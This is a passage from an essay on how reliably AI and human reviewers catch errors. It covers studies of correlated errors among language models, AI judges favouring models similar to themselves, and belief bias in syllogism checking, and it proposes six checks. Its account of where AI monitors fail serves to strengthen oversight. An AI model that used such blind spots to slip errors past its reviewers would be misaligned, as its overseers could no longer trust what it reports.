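Models also share errors with one another, so an organisation that uses a second model as the reviewer to avoid human blind spots may still miss errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

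Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after controlling for whether they shared a developer. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models share errors. Some wrong options would tempt anyone, and mistakes in the answer key would make models appear to share errors when they had answered correctly. But a reviewer still needs to reject tempting wrong options. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, this overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the marking model, because it counted the errors they shared with that model as correct.

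Asking many models and taking the majority answer may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of them answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. If 15 models each had 70% accuracy and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 95% of the time.

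A measure of shared errors has to allow for accuracy, because two good models will agree often just by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is about 0.42. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than independent errors would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their chosen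 answers.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

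In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. If that trend continues, a stronger reviewer will make fewer errors, but those it does make may be more like the errors of the model it reviews. These studies used general knowledge and reasoning questions, so they do not show whether models share belief-consistent errors.

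A reviewer can also know how to detect an error and still not use that knowledge. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source supported its estimate with an impossibly precise confidence interval, 0.06 percentage points wide for a sample of 2,400. When the models reviewed that claim alone, each identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. When the same claim appeared in the discussion, however, the impossible interval influenced them about as much as a valid one.

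Across all three subjects tested, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Written reasoning did not reliably prevent this. In the customer-retention problems, 12% to 29% of traces included doubts about the statistic, depending on the model, but about half or more of those still endorsed the source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one interval suspicious but still gave the source significant weight.

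Telling models exactly which checks to run also made several of them trust valid statistics less, though GPT-5.4's trust fell much less for valid statistics than for impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley note that people also find precise numbers persuasive, but not when they can recognise that the precision is impossible. A human reviewer might therefore catch an impossibly precise number that an AI reviewer misses.

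In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped AI judges less consistently than it helped people. When Claude Sonnet 4's instructions gave it a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. In the same condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to only 20.2%. Such low starting scores suggest that the models were mostly playing the role they had been given, so the result may not apply to beliefs a model acquires in training.

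The panels of AI judges offer clearer evidence that similarity is a problem. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed five models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain the improvement.

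### Rejecting a valid argument because it is surprising

Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting good answers. The students in the 1983 experiments rejected about 44% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, compared with 11% of those with believable ones. The table applies these rates to the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B approved, again assuming that the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's.

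| Arguments the model approved | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 75 | 53 |
| Invalid | 39 | 2 |
| Invalid arguments the reviewer rejects | 11 | 2 |
| Valid arguments the reviewer rejects | 8 | 23 |
| Share invalid before review | 34% | 4% |
| Share invalid after review | 29% | 1% |

The reviewer is strictest about arguments with implausible conclusions, where the model least needs checking. The reviewer rejects 23 good arguments of this kind to catch two bad ones, but rejects only 11 of the 39 bad arguments with plausible conclusions.

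The COVID-19 experiment offers some direct support. When a single adviser argued for the right answer, judges ultimately rejected it in 25% of sessions if it contradicted their first answer, but in only 10% if it matched. The judges had some reason to be wary, because the advisers were wrong about half the time.

Rejecting valid arguments becomes a more important problem as models improve. If a model made no mistakes on syllogisms, reviewers like these students would have no errors to catch, but they would still reject almost half of its valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. In research, those may be the most useful arguments the model produces.

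### Four cases

Whether review helps depends on whether the model errs and whether the reviewer would make a mistake on the same problem.

| | Reviewer errs | Reviewer is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Model errs** | The error gets through. Example: both accept that roses are flowers because both need water. | The reviewer can catch the error. Example: the model turns over both "if" cards in a card problem. |
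| **Model is right** | The reviewer may reject a good answer. Example: the model accepts the valid argument about dolphins in the desert. | The answer stands. Example: both accept that roses need water because all flowers do. |

Belief bias can lead a reviewer to misjudge an argument whether or not the model also gets it wrong. Both a reviewer and a model like Qwen2.5-32B will often accept an invalid argument with a plausible conclusion. If the model almost never makes this error, the reviewer is more likely to be the only one who is wrong.

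It is harder to predict whether reviewers would catch matching errors on the card task. If the model chooses a card because the rule names it, a reviewer with the same habit would approve the choice. If the model picks a combination of cards that people rarely pick, a reviewer who has worked out their own answer should at least notice the difference. When the model makes almost no errors, the main risk is the reviewer's own matching bias.

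Formalist answers follow textbook logic where ordinary speakers would not. In a logic exercise these answers are correct, but a reviewer may reject them. In response to everyday instructions they can be misunderstandings, which a reviewer can catch by reading the instructions in the ordinary way.

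## Checks that do not depend on whether the conclusion is believable

A reviewer who already believes a conclusion needs a check that would give the same result if the conclusion were absurd. The six steps below are meant to provide one. Unlike activation steering, they do not require access to a model's internals.

Suppose a model is summarising research on heart medicines and writes: "Drugs that lower blood pressure reduce the risk of stroke. ACE inhibitors reduce the risk of stroke too, so they must lower blood pressure." ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug, do lower blood pressure, but the argument has the same invalid form as the one about roses.

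| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| 1. Extract the premises and the conclusion | Tests on models, with short artificial arguments |
| 2. Replace the content with letters | Tests on models, mostly as a way to raise accuracy |
| 3. Substitute content with the opposite believability | Standard in experiments, but only a proposal for checking single arguments |
| 4. Translate the argument into logic and run a prover | Tests on syllogisms |
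| 5. Measure reviewers with known errors | A proposal that borrows the design of psychology experiments |
| 6. Pair reviewers whose errors differ | Tests on models; a proposal for people |

### The main test and its score

SemEval, a series of competitions on language understanding, provided the main test of steps two and four. In its 2026 Task 11, teams built systems to judge whether a syllogism is valid, regardless of its content. Teams had 960 English syllogisms for training. The first subtask used English syllogisms, and the second added irrelevant premises that systems had to filter out. The third and fourth repeated these tasks in 12 languages, including Chinese, Swahili and Telugu.

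For the first and third subtasks, the score was

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + TCE))

TCE, the total content effect, differs from the CE used so far. With VP for accuracy on valid, plausible items, II for accuracy on invalid, implausible items, and so on,

TCE = ¼ × ( |VP − VI| + |IP − II| + |VP − IP| + |VI − II| )

The first two gaps measure the effect of plausibility. The other two compare valid with invalid arguments, so TCE also rises when a system labels arguments invalid too often, regardless of plausibility.

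TCE is measured in percentage points, and the choice of unit greatly affects the score. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.29% accuracy and a TCE of 3.21, which gives a score of 95.29 ÷ (1 + ln(1 + 3.21)), or 39.1. If TCE were expressed as a proportion (0.0321), the same system would score 92.4.

One mistake on the English test's 191 syllogisms was enough to cut the score from a perfect 100 to 57.7. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the leaderboard, on which a team with four mistakes scored 95.8. That team's figures are consistent with one mistake in each of the four types of item, which would make the gaps in accuracy between types almost vanish.

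Kartáč and colleagues also simulated systems that were equally accurate on all four types. At 98% accuracy, such a system would have an average TCE of about 2.3 by chance. Only four entries in the first subtask had a content effect significantly different from that of an unbiased system. The ranking of the better systems is therefore weak evidence of which of them has less belief bias.

### Step one: extract the premises and the conclusion

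The reviewer first rewrites the model's argument as separate statements:

- All drugs that lower blood pressure reduce the risk of stroke.
- All ACE inhibitors reduce the risk of stroke.
- Therefore, all ACE inhibitors lower blood pressure.

This removes persuasive wording such as "so they must" and makes a missing link easier to see. But it also requires judgement, because the model's phrase "drugs that lower blood pressure" could mean all such drugs or most of them.

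Real arguments also leave premises unstated. Someone might defend this one by saying it assumes that only drugs that lower blood pressure reduce the risk of stroke. With that premise the argument is valid, but the premise is false, because anticoagulants also reduce the risk, by preventing blood clots. The reviewer should write down any added premise and check whether it is true. Otherwise an argument can rely on background knowledge without anyone noticing, as happened when a model used the fact that birds are not mammals to defend an argument about cows.

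The subtasks with irrelevant premises tested part of this step. Kartáč and colleagues removed one premise at a time and counted it as relevant if the conclusion no longer followed without it. On their own validation data, this method had an F1 score of 87.8 out of 100, compared with 72.7 when the language model chose the premises. F1 penalises both missed and wrongly chosen premises. Muhamad and colleagues found the reverse with Google's stronger Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 98.9 by itself and 95.4 as part of their logic-based system.

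Removing premises works only when the argument is valid, so it cannot identify which premises a model relied on in an invalid argument like the one about ACE inhibitors.

### Step two: replace the content with letters

The reviewer now gives the model the same argument without its subject matter, in a new conversation so that the first answer cannot influence the second:

All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all C are A.

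The two versions have the same form, so they are either both valid or both invalid. If the model accepts the medical version and rejects this one, one of its verdicts is wrong, and the difference in content probably changed its answer.

In an early experiment, Muhamad and colleagues rewrote English syllogisms in this notation, which raised accuracy from 92.1% to 98.95% and cut TCE from 10.6 to 2.1. They do not make clear whether the model or their logic program judged the rewritten versions. Training on arguments without content can also help. In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on syllogisms with placeholders for the content words. The model reached 96.3% accuracy with a TCE of 2.15.

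Models can be less accurate when an argument is written in more formal notation. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained models with fewer than a billion parameters on ordinary text, logical formulas or both. One model got 93% of the test right from text but 66% from formulas in first-order logic. So if the verdict changes on the letter version, the reviewer has reason to examine the argument, but the answer to the letter version is not necessarily correct.

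Verdicts can also change by chance. Muhamad and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash could make different mistakes when they repeated a run, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. Asking the model about each version several times would help separate a content effect from chance.

An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence than a changed one. Poddar and colleagues measure consistency as the share of 40 syllogisms on which a model gives the same answer with real words and with nonsense words. A model that calls every argument valid would be perfectly consistent by this measure, and it would accept both versions of the argument about ACE inhibitors.

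### Step three: substitute content with the opposite believability

Letters remove the pull of belief, but they also make an argument harder to picture. The reviewer can instead keep the form and change one term so that the conclusion becomes false:

- All drugs that lower blood pressure reduce the risk of stroke.
- All anticoagulants reduce the risk of stroke.
- Therefore, all anticoagulants lower blood pressure.

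Anticoagulants do not lower blood pressure, so the conclusion is false, although the premises are as acceptable as before. This proves that the form is invalid, as the dolphin argument did for the argument about roses. A doctor with no training in logic can follow this counterexample and see from it what went wrong.

When a reviewer tests an argument's form by substituting new terms, a false conclusion shows that the form is invalid only if all the premises are true. Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the argument is valid, since the reviewer may not have thought of the right one.

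Asking a model to judge the new version is a separate test. If the model accepts the version about ACE inhibitors and rejects the one about anticoagulants, it is inconsistent. But it could be rejecting the second version because the conclusion is false, not because its logic is better, so it might also reject a valid argument with an equally odd conclusion. Experiments on belief bias use such substitutions to compare average accuracy across many items. It is less clear how well the substitutions would work as a routine check on single arguments.

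### Step four: translate the argument into logic and run a prover

In first-order logic, the argument becomes:

- ∀x (A(x) → B(x))
- ∀x (C(x) → B(x))
- Therefore, ∀x (C(x) → A(x))

The first line means that anything that is A is also B. A theorem prover is a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. It usually adds the opposite of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a contradiction. Here the opposite is that some ACE inhibitor does not lower blood pressure. That is consistent with the premises, because the drug could prevent strokes in another way, so the argument is invalid. The program uses only the argument's form, so the believability of the conclusion cannot affect the result.

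Kartáč and colleagues combined a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the theorem prover Prover9. Syllogisms can be checked without a full prover. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used pattern matching and a language model to identify each argument's form, then looked it up in a list of the 24 traditionally valid forms. Muhamad and colleagues used a similar table. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small text classifier on artificial syllogisms generated from all 256 possible forms, and used no logic program when judging arguments.

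| English syllogisms, first subtask | Logic program | Accuracy | TCE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Lookup table | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Muhamad and colleagues | Lookup table | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Shaikh and colleagues | None | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | None | 97.9% | 2.13 | 45.7 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen model | None | 96.3% | 2.15 | 44.9 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Prover9 | 95.3% | 3.21 | 39.1 |
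| Abi Akl and colleagues, best score | None | 90.6% | 8.55 | 27.8 |

(Muhamad and colleagues print 98.43% for Gemini alone, but they report four errors, which is 97.9%, and only that figure reproduces their score.)

A classifier without a logic program also got everything right, so the table does not show that such a program is necessary. Comparing the same model with and without the program is more informative. On 500 of the training syllogisms, Prover9 raised the small Qwen model's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.8% and cut its TCE from 14.7 to 2.3. When the model judged the formulas itself, its accuracy was only 79.2%, so the benefit came from the prover, not the notation. For Gemini, the lookup table corrected four errors out of 191.

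Results were weaker when the task was closer to real text. Shaikh and colleagues scored 100 on the first three subtasks but 37.8 on the fourth, which combined irrelevant premises with 12 languages. Bansal and colleagues (2025) found that models combined with a logical solver handled counterfactual changes to a problem better than models alone, but were less accurate overall.

### How the prover check fails

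**The translation may be wrong.** A language model usually translates the argument, and the prover's verdict is correct for that translation even if it misstates the original. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, the solver Z3 checked a model's translations of all 960 training syllogisms. It rejected about 98% of the invalid arguments but accepted only 52% of the valid ones.

 

The errors are mostly rejections of valid arguments, because a mistranslation easily breaks a valid argument but rarely repairs an invalid one. In one case, the model apparently read "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as "No humans are made of glass". At these rates, if half of all arguments are valid, Z3's approvals are right 96% of the time and its rejections only 67%. A reviewer should therefore check the translation before accepting any rejection, including the correct rejection of the ACE inhibitor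 argument.

**The translation may import beliefs.** Z3's verdicts had a TCE of 26, mostly because of the lean towards "invalid". The content effect, by the CE formula in the first section, was about −0.02, so these translations show no ordinary belief bias. But a translation could still add beliefs to an argument. Muhamad and colleagues illustrate their method with an argument about housecats that chase mice, which concludes that all cats are animals. The premises of their rewritten version are instead that all felines are animals and that all cats are animals (the original conclusion), and it concludes that all cats are felines. This may be a slip in the paper, but a model that filled in familiar facts would make the same kind of mistake.

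The lookup table can fail when another language uses one word for two terms. One French test item used "chien" for both "dog" and "canine", so "All dogs are canines" became "All dogs are dogs" and the table rejected a valid argument. Muhamad and colleagues avoided such errors in the third subtask by converting the arguments to English first.

**The strict reading may be the wrong one.** Kartáč and colleagues took "It is not true that any flower is a plant" to mean that some flowers are not plants, while the answer key uses the reading that none are. The key also labels the argument "No birds are fish, all birds are animals, so some animals are birds" invalid. The conclusion follows from the second premise if birds exist, but the argument lacks the standard arrangement of terms. A lookup table excludes it for the same reason, so a perfect score partly reflects agreement with the key's conventions.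 An overseer who applied such conventions to ordinary prose would repeat the formalist errors described earlier.

**A valid argument can have false premises.** If the reviewer adds the premise that only drugs that lower blood pressure reduce the risk of stroke, the prover will mark the argument about ACE inhibitors as valid. Someone who knows medicine still has to reject the premise.

### Step five: measure reviewers with known errors

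An organisation can estimate how often its reviewers miss invalid arguments with believable conclusions by mixing some, such as the argument about ACE inhibitors, into their normal work. The mix should also include valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. If reviewers see both valid and invalid arguments, with believable and unbelievable conclusions for each, the organisation can calculate d′ and c for each reviewer and see whether they have trouble telling valid arguments from invalid ones or approve too readily when a conclusion sounds true.

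Small tests give imprecise estimates of how often a reviewer misses errors. If a reviewer misses 14 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from about 48% to 85%. With 70 misses out of 100, it narrows to between 60% and 78%.

The best items are errors the model has made, since reviewers may find those harder than other errors. But errors that people have already caught may be easier than the ones they missed, which steps three and four can help find. The answers also need checking. Kartáč and colleagues examined 21 cases in which their system disagreed with the training labels, and the label was wrong in ten of them.

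Known errors would also show whether an aid or a training course helps. The existing evidence on people is indirect:

- **Removing content** takes away the belief, but people still got only about half of the problems with a valid conclusion right when Eisape and colleagues used neutral terms. On the card task, people do worse with letters and numbers than with the drinking rule. A counterexample from step three may therefore help people more than letters do.
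- **Hiding the conclusion** makes the reviewer work out what follows from the premises. In the 1983 experiments, students who worked in that direction accepted valid but unbelievable conclusions 70% of the time, compared with 56% overall. But they chose the approach themselves, and people are reluctant to answer "nothing follows", which is the right answer for the ACE inhibitor premises.
- **Training in logic** may not be enough. Stricter instructions left a large belief bias in 1983, and skill at syllogisms was only weakly related to how well people judged GPT-3.5's answers. Neither result tests a course in logic.

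An organisation could give half its reviewers an aid, then compare how many planted errors each group misses and how many valid arguments it rejects.

### Step six: pair reviewers whose errors differ

The results from step five can also guide the choice of a second reviewer. Suppose the first reviewer misses 30 of 100 planted errors. One candidate also misses 30, including 25 that the first reviewer missed. Another misses 45, including only 10 that the first reviewer missed. The second candidate is the better choice, despite missing more errors on its own, because the pair would miss 10 errors instead of 25.

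Adding a second reviewer may lead to more valid arguments being rejected if either reviewer can block an argument. For example, if each wrongly rejects 20% of valid arguments, and their mistakes are independent, the pair will reject 36%.

Li and colleagues tried a similar pairing with models. A strong model made one error on the 191 English syllogisms, and their placeholder-trained model corrected it. But the published accuracies imply that the two models disagreed on eight arguments and that the strong model was right on seven. Always trusting the placeholder-trained model would have lowered accuracy, so a pair also needs a good rule for settling disagreements.

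FregeLogic had five combinations of model and prompt vote on whether each argument was valid, and used the prover Z3 to decide the 76 cases in which the vote was three to two. Z3 reversed the majority's answer in 30 of these cases, correctly in 19 and wrongly in 11. Accuracy on invalid arguments with believable conclusions rose from 90.2% to 94.5%, but accuracy on valid arguments with unbelievable ones fell from 96.0% to 93.8%. Z3 was not used on arguments where all five combinations made the same mistake.

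A person and a prover may make a better pair, because people tend to accept believable invalid arguments, while a prover with a poor translation tends to reject valid ones. Two people with different knowledge could also complement each other. A pharmacologist could check the premises about ACE inhibitors, while someone who doesn't know what the drugs do could check the inference without being swayed by the conclusion. The second reviewer would need to work without seeing the model's verdict, because people without expertise often defer to it.
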